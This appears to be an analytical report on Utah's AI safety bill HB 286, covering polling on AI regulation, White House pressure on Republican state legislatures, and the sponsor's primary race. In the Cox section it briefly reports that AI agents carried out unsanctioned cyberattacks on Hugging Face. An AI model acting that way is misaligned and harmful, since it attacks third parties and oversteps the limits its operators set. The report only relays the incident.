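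The formula assumes that the question was fair, and interviewing more people doesn't correct an unfair one. The AI Policy Institute, a research group whose report argues that voters want binding rules, showed how much wording can matter by asking the same people about data centers twice. 57% chose to ban local data centers when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38% chose the ban when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules. Both questions described the ban identically, and the 19-point difference is several times the margin of error.

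Mentioning children has a similar effect. In May 2025, Echelon Insights polled 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed preemption. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 50% of Republicans opposed a ten-year ban on states regulating AI, and 31% supported it. But 68% of Republicans said Congress should not stop states from regulating AI when the reason given was that doing so could roll back online protections for children and teenagers.

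One-sided wording could therefore explain a large part of the 90% result in Utah. The question gave protecting children as a purpose and mentioned no drawbacks or objections. Public Opinion Strategies need not have been dishonest. A sponsor can get a favorable number by asking about the most attractive part of its proposal and putting the best results in a press release, even if all of those results are accurate.

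### Letting the other side make its case

A better way to test support for a bill is to describe it, give the arguments on each side and then ask for a decision, as the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does. In an earlier survey of 3,610 registered voters, it gave respondents a briefing on each AI proposal and arguments for and against it, which experts from each side had reviewed. It surveyed another 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Many found the argument that regulation might harm innovation convincing, but majorities of both parties still favored all five proposals for regulating AI within the United States (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). This is stronger evidence for the critics' view of public opinion than anything they cited in February, because respondents had heard the White House's main argument before deciding.

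Nobody cited a poll that explained HB 286 and presented the arguments for and against it. A fair question would have said that the bill required large developers to publish plans and that they could be fined for breaking them. It would also have included Fiefia's argument about Adam Raine, Cullimore's objection to regulating development, and the White House's warning about competition with China.

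Ordinary poll questions can include a tradeoff in a single sentence. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a Fox News poll that December, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

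Support was much lower in a survey of 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026, just after Utah's session ended. The Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 43% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% were more afraid that strict government regulation might let China take the lead. The other 23% were not sure. The Fox question also mentioned China, but respondents could choose a "careful approach" without thinking of government. To favor regulation in the Napolitan survey, they had to accept strict government regulation and the risk of losing to China. Even so, more Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) thought limited regulation was riskier. HB 286 was a mild bill, so a question about strict regulation probably understates support for it.

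### Polls by organizations outside the Utah fight

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it reports that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Only 13% thought it was doing enough. Among Democrats, 89% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, including 49% who were very concerned. Among Republicans, the figures were 78% and 28%. The institute's figures of 89% and 95% would not suggest that the typical Republican was uneasy about AI and the typical Democrat more alarmed.

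For its *AI Topline*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 people in February and March whether there was too little, too much or about the right amount of government regulation of AI. 65% said too little, as did 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Another 39% of Republicans said the amount was about right.

Other pollsters got different totals from similar questions. In a June poll of 2,585 respondents for The Center Square, a news service, 45% of registered voters said there was too little regulation, 23% said it was about right and 13% said there was too much. The poll offered a middle answer, which probably explains part of the gap from Quinnipiac's 74% but can't explain the gap from Annenberg, which offered one too. About a fifth of The Center Square's respondents gave none of the three answers, so its questionnaire may have made it easier to give no opinion.

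A Vanderbilt University poll in March found more support for regulating AI among Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%), according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by October, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation. Overall support had risen six points since December, to 66%.

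Navigator is a progressive project, but pollsters with conservative audiences got similar answers. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of voters told Fox News in May that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. An October Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new rules and thought the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. The sponsors' preferences are unlikely to explain these results, because pollsters on both sides of politics agree so closely.

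A majority of Republicans in these polls wanted more regulation, but the share was usually between 53% and 61%, far short of nine in ten. Most of the questions did not mention children, and mentioning them raises support. In the institute's December survey, just over 60% of Trump voters backed state regulation, while 77% wanted companies to be liable for harm to children (Newsom 2026, *American Voters Support State-Level AI Regulation*).

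Utah voters in the Sutherland survey supported regulating AI even though they gave state and federal government the least responsibility for keeping children safe with it, behind parents, tech companies and schools. Between 73% and 87% favored some regulation in every area of life except the family, where Monson suspects that people misunderstood the question. Voters also ranked tech companies second, after parents, in responsibility for keeping harmful AI content away from children. HB 286 fits these answers fairly well because it placed its duties on companies. It also let them decide how to meet those duties, which is close to Monson's recommendation of general guidelines that preserve companies' autonomy.

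### State rules or a national policy

Opponents of state regulation had their own polls. TechNet, the trade association that spoke against HB 286 in committee, reported in its *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) that 67% of voters were concerned that a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws would make it harder to beat China in AI. Republicans were more concerned (72%) than Democrats (65%). TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 75% of 1,978 registered voters wanted a single national policy on AI development in November 2025, shortly before Trump signed his order.

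TechNet's wording favored its side, just as the words "suicide" and "sexual exploitation" favored the other. It described a fragmented patchwork that might help China, which few people would want. But TechNet's question was more relevant in one respect, because TechNet asked about the development of AI, which HB 286 covered, whereas the Institute for Family Studies asked about AI's use in businesses and homes.

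The two sides' numbers can both be accurate because many people want both a national policy and state laws. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. If that figure and TechNet's 75% are both right, at least 48% of voters hold both views, since the two groups add up to 148%. This is only a rough calculation because the polls were six months apart and had different samples.

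The AI Policy Institute got almost the same number by asking directly. In June 2026, it gave likely voters three choices. Half wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passed a federal law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, 16% wanted to bar states from regulating it, and the rest were unsure. Among Republicans, the figures were 47%, 20% and 20%. Either side can count the half who chose the first option. Supporters of state laws can add them to the 20% and say that 70% want states to have a role, while supporters of preemption can add them to the 16% and say that 66% would accept federal law taking over.

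Congress had passed no such law when the White House sent its memo, so the condition these voters set for stopping the states had not been met. That puts them closer to Fiefia's position than to the White House's, at least for now. They might well have backed the White House if it had been defending a federal law that protected children.

### Where Utah voters probably stood

Most Utah voters would probably have supported HB 286 if a pollster had described it fairly, and so would most of the state's Republicans. Support between 60% and 75% seems more realistic than 90%. The lower end is close to Utah Republicans' support for state regulation and to national support for more regulation. The upper end allows for the effect of mentioning children. It also matches a poll from Massachusetts, a far more Democratic state, where three-quarters of voters favored a set of AI rules under debate in July,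 according to GBH (2026). The bill containing those rules would also have required major developers to create safety frameworks.

The parts of HB 286 unrelated to children are unlikely to have caused its failure. State senator Dan McCay had objected that the bill also protected whistleblowers, but 70% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported such protections for employees of AI companies. Voters in that survey also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, which suggests that HB 286, if anything, gave companies more freedom than most people wanted.

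It is harder to say how many of these supporters felt strongly. In the January poll, 76% strongly supported safety protocols, but people can agree strongly with a statement they had never thought about before the interview. In one Republican firm's polling, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in November, at 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

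Trump's supporters might also have answered differently if they had known that his White House opposed the bill, since voters often take their cue from a leader they trust. The best clue is another result from the January poll, in which 61% of Utah voters opposed what the Deseret News called "Trump's order blocking state AI legislation". Trump won about 59% of the Utah vote in 2024. If the sample matched that electorate, about a third of his voters must have opposed the order even if everyone else did too. But unless the question named him, some of them may not have known the order was his.

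## How Republican officials responded in Utah and other states

Republican officials were more willing to criticize the White House's pressure on states than to defy it with their votes. Governor Spencer Cox and dozens of Republican legislators objected publicly during 2026, but none of the Republican-led legislatures that the White House reportedly lobbied passed a law like HB 286. Votes are better evidence of willingness to resist the White House than public objections are, because signing a letter is much less risky than defying the president on a bill. Many of the objections also repeated what the same people had said in 2025, before the memo.

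### Utah's governor and legislative leaders

Cox responded on 19 February, a week after the memo, at a governors' summit in Washington. KUER reported his view that "regulation should be left to the states". Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) reported that he also supported the administration's drive for American leadership in AI. He did not object to a company developing its model to compete with China, but said he would get involved if it sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He expected the Supreme Court to back him.

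Cox's response to the memo clearly defended states' rights but only weakly defended HB 286. The bill's rules on weapons and cyberattacks applied to companies because they developed powerful models, and Cox seemed willing to leave that development alone. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, made the same distinction between developing AI and using it when he objected to the bill. Cox had made this argument before the memo. In *'States must act'*, Cabrera quotes him telling technology executives in December 2025 that a "sexualized chat bot" was the government's business but the development of AI was not.

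Officials in Cox's administration emphasized different things. At a panel in Salt Lake City on 3 March, Margaret Busse, who runs the department that oversees Utah's AI policy office, agreed with Cullimore that the state should regulate how companies deploy AI and not how they develop it. Aimee Winder Newton, who directs the Utah Office of Families, did not trust technology companies to negotiate "unless they're forced to", the Deseret News reported.

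In 2025, House Republican leaders joined a letter, written by Fiefia, that urged Utah's US senators to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In 2026, House Speaker Mike Schultz sympathized with the White House's concerns, and on 2 March he told the Deseret News that lawmakers needed more time to work through the "troubling" parts of HB 286. A legislator can defend the state's right to regulate AI and still dislike a particular bill. But Utah's leaders moved closer to the White House, which suggests that the memo did not cause a backlash among them.

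Supporters of the bill tried to change state leaders' minds. One of the billboards in Salt Lake City read "Hey, David Sacks. Stay away from our AI transparency bills", Axios reported. The other claimed that 90% of Utahns supported "AI transparency and child safety legislation", which exaggerated the January poll's findings even further. About a dozen child-safety groups wrote to legislative leaders that nothing in HB 286 conflicted with Republican priorities. Jennie DeSerio and eight other parents whose children had died or been harmed after heavy use of AI-driven platforms asked Cox and the leaders to reconsider. The bill still did not get a vote. Fiefia was conciliatory in February, telling KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue".

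Cox's break with Trump sharpened in September, but for other reasons. On 14 September he published an open letter asking Congress to make AI companies report safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and submit their most advanced models to independent evaluation, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The first two requests were central to HB 286. The third was stricter than Fiefia's bill, which required developers only to explain how they used outside evaluators. The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gehrke's (2026) Salt Lake Tribune article, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, contrasted the two men's positions.

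Cox had changed his mind about regulating AI development. He attributed his concern to a recent incident in which AI agents carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a machine learning platform, rather than to the dispute over HB 286. He also wanted Congress to create "a consistent national framework". He was now closer to the White House on who should regulate the most powerful models, but further from it on how strict the rules should be.

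### The narrower chatbot bill

Unlike HB 286, Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, covered only companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and the White House had not publicly opposed it. In January, Cullimore expected the Senate to support HB 438 because it focused on consumer protection, KSL reported, and he became its Senate sponsor. A House committee approved it 8–1 on 12 February, the day of the memo, and the full House passed it eight days later with one vote against. House Republicans were evidently still willing to pass some AI legislation after the memo.

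Fiefia's original version of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required companies to adopt safety protocols, measure how well they worked, allow outside evaluations and publish reports. Cullimore's last rewrite, which the Legislature stamped at 7:35 p.m. on 5 March, concentrated on disclosure, data protection and minors. Companies would have had to block content encouraging suicide, refer users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and give parents tools to limit or disable access. According to the Better Utah Institute's tracker, this version required reminding minors every three hours that they were talking to an AI, instead of every hour as in the House version. Fines would have been up to $2,500 per violation, compared with millions in HB 286.

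PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) lists three new versions of the bill on 5 March. In the Senate vote that day, with two members absent, the bill received 12 of the 15 votes it needed. Republicans hold well over half the seats, so several of them must have voted against a bill sponsored by their majority leader. The last-minute rewriting may have lost votes, or senators may have had other objections.

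A milder bill that the leaders backed failed in the same session, so supporters of HB 286 cannot assume it would have passed without the White House memo.

The legislature did pass a narrower AI bill, HB 276, on fake intimate images, sponsored by Republican Representative Ariel Defay. Cox signed it, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). In February, Cabrera described the proposal as requiring large platforms to get a person's consent before their tools generated an intimate image of that person, and to disclose how an image had been altered. The House had approved it unanimously.

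### Two letters from state lawmakers

On 3 March, the day the Utah House sent HB 286 back to the Rules Committee, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump. MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026) reports that the letter was organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group whose president had attacked Sacks over the memo. The signers were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills. They asked the White House to work with them on a national framework and to stop trying to block state AI laws, "including those advanced by Republican legislatures".

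The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in full, is very polite. The signers began by saying they strongly supported the administration's commitment to American leadership in AI. They blamed unnamed "officials", not Trump, and offered to help keep state laws consistent with each other. Signing evidently did not commit a legislator to defying the administration. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, told Axios he would ask the White House for its views on his own bill, which would deny AI legal personhood, once he finished revising it. The White House did not respond directly to Axios's questions about the letter.

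The 51 signers were a little over 1% of the roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators in the United States. Thirteen came from Ohio, where state senator Louis Blessing was the first to sign. Only two came from Utah, Senator Heidi Balderree and Representative Paul Cutler. Fiefia did not sign. Two came from Tennessee, and none came from Florida, Louisiana, Missouri or Nebraska. Legislators in the states under pressure may have been afraid to sign, though the list may also reflect whom the organizers happened to reach.

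A larger group wrote to Congress on 16 June to oppose a clause in a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) lists 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, from 42 states. Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Blessing, and Americans for Responsible Innovation again helped organize it.

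The signers objected that the clause would override state laws, such as those on models trained on child abuse material, without creating federal protections to replace them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They expected technology companies to "weaponize" the clause in court against laws it was not meant to cover. They asked Congress to reject the clause but said they were ready to work on a national policy.

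Republican dissent appeared to have grown quickly. The number of Republican signers had almost doubled, and only 19 of those on the second list had also signed in March. Utah's Republican signers rose from two to six, including Fiefia, and a Utah Democrat, Senator Nate Blouin, also signed. Some of these legislators may have signed because of what happened to HB 286.

The signers of the June letter did not mention the memo, the White House or Trump. They objected to a draft by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress, so a Republican could sign without criticizing the president. The letter is therefore good evidence that many Republican legislators disliked preemption, but only slight evidence that the memo had turned them against it. Republicans had been objecting to preemption for a year. In a 2025 letter published by the Republican Governors Association, Republican governors asked Congress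 to drop the proposed ten-year ban, citing Utah's AI disclosure law as one worth keeping. Pluribus News' *Trump's AI preemption push sparks GOP outcry in states* described similar complaints from Republican governors, attorneys general and lawmakers before Trump signed the December executive order.

### Tennessee and Nebraska

By April, White House officials had contacted legislators about bills in Tennessee and Nebraska that closely resembled HB 286. Some of those involved described this to Axios as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills, and one Republican legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats". But another source said the bills came up during broader conversations about the president's priorities. A White House official said only that the administration was eager to work with partners on its national framework.

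The bills were similar because the Secure AI Project, which had helped shape HB 286, also promoted the Nebraska and Tennessee bills. Its policy analyst Andrew Doris testified for the Nebraska bill, as Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) records, and presented the Tennessee bill to that state's AI advisory council. This gave the White House some reason to treat the three bills as one campaign. It also weakens the complaint about a patchwork, because an advocacy group copying rules from state to state would make state laws more uniform.

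State senator Ken Yager, a Republican, sponsored Tennessee's SB 2171. The bill would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, and large chatbot providers to publish child safety plans. Both would have had to report safety incidents to the state. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told a Senate committee on 6 April that the bill's requirements, including third-party audits, would put Tennessee "on a collision course with federal AI policy". It also argued that the child-safety exception in the December order did not cover plans for catastrophic risks.

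The next day, Yager told the committee, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House." He said a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill, which no longer regulated companies simply for being frontier developers, "[o]nly chatbots". If his description was accurate, the amendment removed the part that NetChoice considered outside the exception and kept the part about children. Axios's February account said White House officials had not offered Fiefia such a change.

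Reports disagree about how much of Tennessee's original bill survived. A week after Yager spoke, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reported that the bill still required large AI companies to plan for catastrophic risks. According to the article, the amendments focused the requirements on large companies and on chatbots with at least one million monthly users, narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies publish summaries of their safety practices instead of full internal disclosures. StateScoop could not tell which changes came from the administration. Doris told the advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and the sponsors had incorporated its feedback. He argued that even the broader version fell within the administration's exceptions because it did not dictate how to build models.

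Yager's statement is the more reliable account of the 7 April amendment, because he was explaining his own bill to colleagues. But BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists three more Senate amendments over the following week, and one of them could have changed the bill's scope again.

Accepting the White House's suggestion didn't save the Tennessee bill. On 15 April, the Senate sent it back to committee. The next day, the House passed its own version 94–0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate received that version on 20 April, and the legislature adjourned three days later without enacting it. House Republicans were thus willing to pass some form of the bill even after they knew of the White House's involvement. It is unclear whether the White House wanted the Senate to stop the bill or senators ran out of time.

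In Nebraska, Republican senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 would originally have required large developers and chatbot providers to publish plans for reducing catastrophic risks and risks to children, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. A committee advanced it 7–0 with amendments. Axios reported that legislators narrowed it to chatbots after the White House made contact. The bill still failed when the legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, as LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows.

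By then, Nebraska had enacted chatbot rules through another bill. Three days earlier, the governor had signed LB 525, which combined rules on farmers' data with a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act (Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026)). It passed 49–0, with Storer voting in favor. Legislators had added parts of an earlier chatbot bill, LB 1185, to it (FastDemocracy (2026)). Senator Eliot Bostar had proposed LB 1185 to make AI services tell users under 18 that they were not talking to a human (Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026)). The passage of LB 525 may have made Storer's own bill seem unnecessary, since little remained in her bill except rules for chatbots.

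### Louisiana, Missouri and Florida

There is less evidence from Louisiana and Missouri, and it comes mainly from AP's report in April that bills there had stalled because of the administration's resistance. One of them may be Louisiana's SB 474, the Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act, which LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, groups with California's SB 53 and the Tennessee bill. Bills often stall in any legislature, and without a memo like Utah's or a statement like Yager's, it is hard to say how much the White House contributed. Two Louisiana legislators signed the June letter to Congress, but nobody from Missouri did.

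Florida's dispute differed because its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was demanding AI rules himself. His proposed AI Bill of Rights had more than a dozen provisions on consumer protection, child safety and developers' accountability, according to Mintz. It was much broader than HB 286, and its supporters could not present it as a modest transparency bill. The Republican legislators who wrote to Trump in March cited a Daily Signal report that the White House was working against DeSantis's proposal.

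The Florida Senate passed the bill in the first week of March. Axios reported that Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the House, told reporters afterward that he would not bring it up for a vote and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Perez may not have needed much persuasion. He had been feuding with DeSantis over other matters since early 2025, and AI companies had their own ways to influence Florida politics, including super PAC money.

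Florida therefore gives some support to both sides. A Republican governor and a Republican-led Senate acted against the White House's wishes, which is more than anyone in Utah's leadership did. But the White House needed only one ally to stop them, because that ally controlled the state House's calendar. DeSantis is also weak evidence that the administration's AI policy turned Republicans into critics, because he had already run against Trump for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination.

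### Which bills passed

Bills about particular uses of AI did better than bills about the companies that develop it. Utah enacted a law on intimate images, and Nebraska enacted one on chatbots. Tennessee's governor signed six measures on AI and related subjects, including limits on smartphones in schools, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Orrick, a law firm, lists one law that bars companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, with a $5,000 penalty per violation, and another that excludes AI from the legal definition of a person. But HB 286 failed in Utah, and the bills modeled on it failed in Tennessee and Nebraska.

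White House pressure probably explains part of this difference, but HB 438 in Utah and the narrowed bills in Tennessee and Nebraska failed even though they were presented as child-safety measures. The laws that passed were mostly simpler and required less of the largest AI companies. Legislators may also have had their own reasons to prefer them, as Cullimore did long before the memo.

Despite the results in Republican states, Republicans sometimes support transparency bills. In June, ABC News reported that Illinois legislators had passed a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to take precautions against catastrophes and hire independent auditors to check their compliance. The bill goes further than HB 286 and won nearly unanimous support from both parties. Democrats control Illinois, so Republicans there could not have stopped the bill and had little to gain by obeying the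 White House. Republicans in Utah or Tennessee faced a harder choice, because their votes would decide whether their state defied a president of their own party.

The administration's claim that it had never told a state it could not protect children is narrowly worded. It is consistent with the Nebraska chatbot law and with Yager's description of the Tennessee amendment, but less so with the Utah memo, in which officials rejected HB 286 outright, including its child protection plan.

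### Cheap success or an open split

The pressure took little effort and mostly succeeded in limiting legislation. A memo, some private conversations and a phone call helped stop or shrink bills in several states. The administration had not needed to carry out its larger threats. As of mid-June, according to ABC News, there was no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money under the December order. It is hard to find a Republican legislative leader who supported the administration's AI policy before February and turned against it because of the memo.

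The effect on the rest of the party is less clear. Some legislators carried on as before. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who sponsored a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, told NPR in March that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing, because Washington took too long. She later signed the June letter. Legislators also introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

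Other Republican officials grew more receptive to the White House. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, had called the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "genuinely scary". He was more optimistic about the framework for federal legislation that the White House released in March, though he still worried about Trump's closeness to the AI industry. Utah's leaders also opposed a sweeping ban but found parts of the administration's later approach acceptable.

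The memo made an existing disagreement more visible. It gave legislators in 21 other states a specific complaint to include in a letter to the president, and it gave reporters a simple story about conflict among Republicans. In February, the White House wrote that a Republican bill was unfixable, but by April it was suggesting amendments by phone. The reaction in Utah may have prompted this change, though the March framework had also given officials a clearer idea of which state laws they could tolerate. Yager disclosed the call in a public hearing the same day.

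## The bill sponsor's primary election

On 23 June 2026, less than four months after HB 286 died, Fiefia challenged the sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary for Utah Senate District 18. McCay had called the bill's death a good thing. Fiefia won by 39 percentage points. But McCay had problems with voters that were unrelated to the bill, and local experts mostly cited those when explaining his defeat.

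The State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026), the official final count, gives Fiefia 7,038 votes (69.5%) and McCay 3,088 (30.5%). Only registered Republicans could vote. About 96% of the votes came from the Salt Lake County side of the district. In that county, 28.9% of active registered Republicans voted, compared with 34.9% statewide. The canvass has no turnout figure for the district. If the district's active registered Republicans voted at the county's rate, there were about 35,000 of them, and roughly one in five voted for Fiefia.

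### How far Fiefia ran on AI

The memo did not cause Fiefia to run. KSL's *This Utah Republican is challenging a longtime GOP lawmaker* reported his plans in 2025, before he had unveiled HB 286. In KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*, McCay said he learned of the challenge late that year, several weeks after Fiefia had agreed to endorse him for re-election. Fiefia said he decided at the "last second". The dispute with the White House could therefore have affected how well Fiefia did, but not whether McCay faced a serious opponent.

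Fiefia made regulating the technology industry a centerpiece of his campaign. AP reported that he told Republican activists at the April meeting in Riverton that AI was "going to be our biggest fight". He had managed a Google team that helped companies use an early AI model, and said the experience had convinced him that large technology firms cared about making money and not about "doing right for the human race".

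Fiefia did not act as though his dispute with the White House was losing him Republican votes. When someone at the meeting asked about his defiance, he answered that defending states' rights mattered even more when his own party held the presidency, because it showed that a principle was at stake. He described the administration's position as "We want zero regulations on AI". This was an exaggeration, since the framework the White House released in March would have let states keep some rules protecting children. It was also much more combative than his reaction in February, when he had called the memo the start of a partnership. A week before the primary, he signed the state legislators' letter to Congress against preemption.

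Some of his other appeals to voters focused less on AI. According to the Deseret News (2026), his social media pitch stressed his personal life over his legislative record. He described himself as a husband, father and business owner who was tired of politicians repeating the same promises while "regular people kept paying the price". Any challenger could have used that message against an opponent who had been in the legislature since 2012.

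McCay did not campaign much on the dispute either. He criticized HB 286 when AP asked about it, but his mailers and billboards regularly promoted his record on taxes, which he said he had helped cut by $1.5 billion. He also argued that his seniority mattered at the Capitol. His campaign had to disown an advertisement that wrongly claimed an endorsement from US Senator John Curtis, and a spokesperson said McCay had never approved it and had apologized to Curtis. Voters therefore heard a good deal from Fiefia about the dangers of AI but probably much less from McCay about why he thought the White House was right.

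### Trump and AI money in the race

Neither Trump nor the White House seems to have taken a side in the District 18 race. Trump endorsed all three Republican members of Congress from Utah who were seeking re-election, but no endorsement of McCay or White House effort to defeat Fiefia appears in coverage of the race. Republicans could therefore like both Trump and Fiefia. The race would have been a much harder test if Trump had asked them to vote against Fiefia, who had defied White House staff.

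The congressional results also suggest that Fiefia's victory was not part of a revolt against the president. Two of the members Trump endorsed, Blake Moore and Celeste Maloy, faced challengers on the same day. Moore won 56.7% of the vote and Maloy 65.7%.

It is unclear whether any AI-funded group spent money in the District 18 race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that Fiefia campaigned against the money of AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs". Such groups may have been spending against him, or he may only have been attacking what they did elsewhere. Neither Axios nor the local reports on the race named a group or gave an amount. Utah requires candidates to disclose each contribution they receive, but those filings would not cover advertisements that an outside group bought itself. AI money did reach other races in the state. An Anthropic-funded group spent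 just under $1 million on advertisements for Maloy, according to the Deseret News.

### Why McCay lost

At the Republican convention in April, before the primary, Fiefia won nearly 59% of the delegates, and KSL's *Here's what to watch for on primary Election Day in Utah* reported that McCay came within two votes of elimination. No comparable measure exists from before the memo, so it is impossible to tell whether Fiefia gained support in February or already had it.

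In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, Utah State University political scientist Damon Cann gave two main reasons for the result: some voters resented McCay's part in creating a new state flag, and Fiefia was already popular in territory he represented in the Utah House. Cann did not mention HB 286. Lobbyist Spencer Stokes also blamed the flag, saying in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) that McCay lost the support of a conservative bloc over it.

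The canvass allows a check on the second explanation. Fiefia's House district lay entirely in Salt Lake County, so he had never represented the Senate district's voters in Utah County. He won 276 of their 408 votes, or about 68%, two points below his share in Salt Lake County. That is few voters, but the result suggests that his support did not depend on people he already represented.

Taylor Morgan, a political consultant, attributed the result to the campaign itself. In Utah News Dispatch's *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets* (2026), he said that Fiefia had "outworked" McCay and raised the money he needed, while McCay ran a "very vanilla campaign". Before the vote, Morgan thought Fiefia's supporters might be more likely to turn out, which could have mattered a good deal in a district where most Republicans probably stayed home. Hard work would also explain why Fiefia did well in places that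 were new to him.

McCay thought voters were angry about the cost of living. He told the Tribune that gas and groceries had become more expensive under a president who had promised the opposite, and that this had produced "a whole lot of frustration at incumbents". His constituents did not feel the benefit of small annual tax cuts while their property taxes were rising. He also thought that sponsoring roughly $1 billion in subsidies for professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district, had hurt him. If McCay was right about prices, Trump did lose him votes, but because of the economy rather than AI.

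Fiefia said that he won by listening, and that the issues he heard about most often were affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. "When it comes to protecting our children, that will always resonate with Utahns", he told the Tribune. He had an interest in crediting his own issue, just as McCay had an interest in blaming a national mood beyond any senator's control. Fiefia did not claim that voters had talked to him about HB 286 or the memo, and he put AI alongside two subjects on which he had no dispute with the White House.

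### Adams, Lee and the Stratos data center

Two other prominent Republican incumbents lost the same night. Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, came second in District 7 with 34.1% of the vote, behind the attorney Stephanie Hollist with 43.1%. Trevor Lee, a state representative known for his hard line on immigration and LGBTQ issues, lost to Bob Stevenson, a county commissioner who had about 65% of the vote the night after the election.

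Adams's defeat had a good deal to do with AI, but the issue was a proposed data center rather than a law like HB 286. The data center, called the Stratos Project, is planned for Hansel Valley, in northern Utah's Box Elder County, and its best-known backer is the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary. Developers build very large data centers mainly to train and run AI models, which need enormous amounts of electricity. KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* reports that the long-range plan called for up to 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors.

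Adams chaired the Military Installation Development Authority, a special district that enabled the project and limited its taxes. The Box Elder County Commission then consented to the project in May, at a meeting where hundreds protested. Opponents feared for the water supply, energy prices and the Great Salt Lake, which is already shrinking. More than half of Utahns opposed the project, according to the Deseret News. Adams called for cutting its size by 75%, but he still lost. He is the only sitting Senate president or House speaker in modern Utah history to have lost a primary. Two county commissioners who had voted for the project also lost, and one of them, Lee Perry, said that issue alone had decided the election.

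Cann thought Adams would almost certainly have had an easy primary without Stratos. Other observers gave more weight to older complaints. Leah Murray of Weber State University told KSL that voters had long been annoyed with the legislature's leaders and that Adams was the one they could punish. He had also faced criticism over claims that he influenced a law inspired by a relative's criminal case. A national super PAC, Make Liberty Win, spent more than $100,000 against him.

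Mason Hughes, one of Hollist's campaign consultants, told the Tribune that before the news about Stratos, voters mostly asked his canvassers what kind of Republican she was. Afterward, he said, they most often asked whether she was corrupt. These voters suspected that officials were serving developers at their expense. In a 2024 statewide survey by the Utah Foundation, a nonpartisan research group, 71% of respondents had already agreed that the state's politicians were too beholden to special interests and ignored the people's will.

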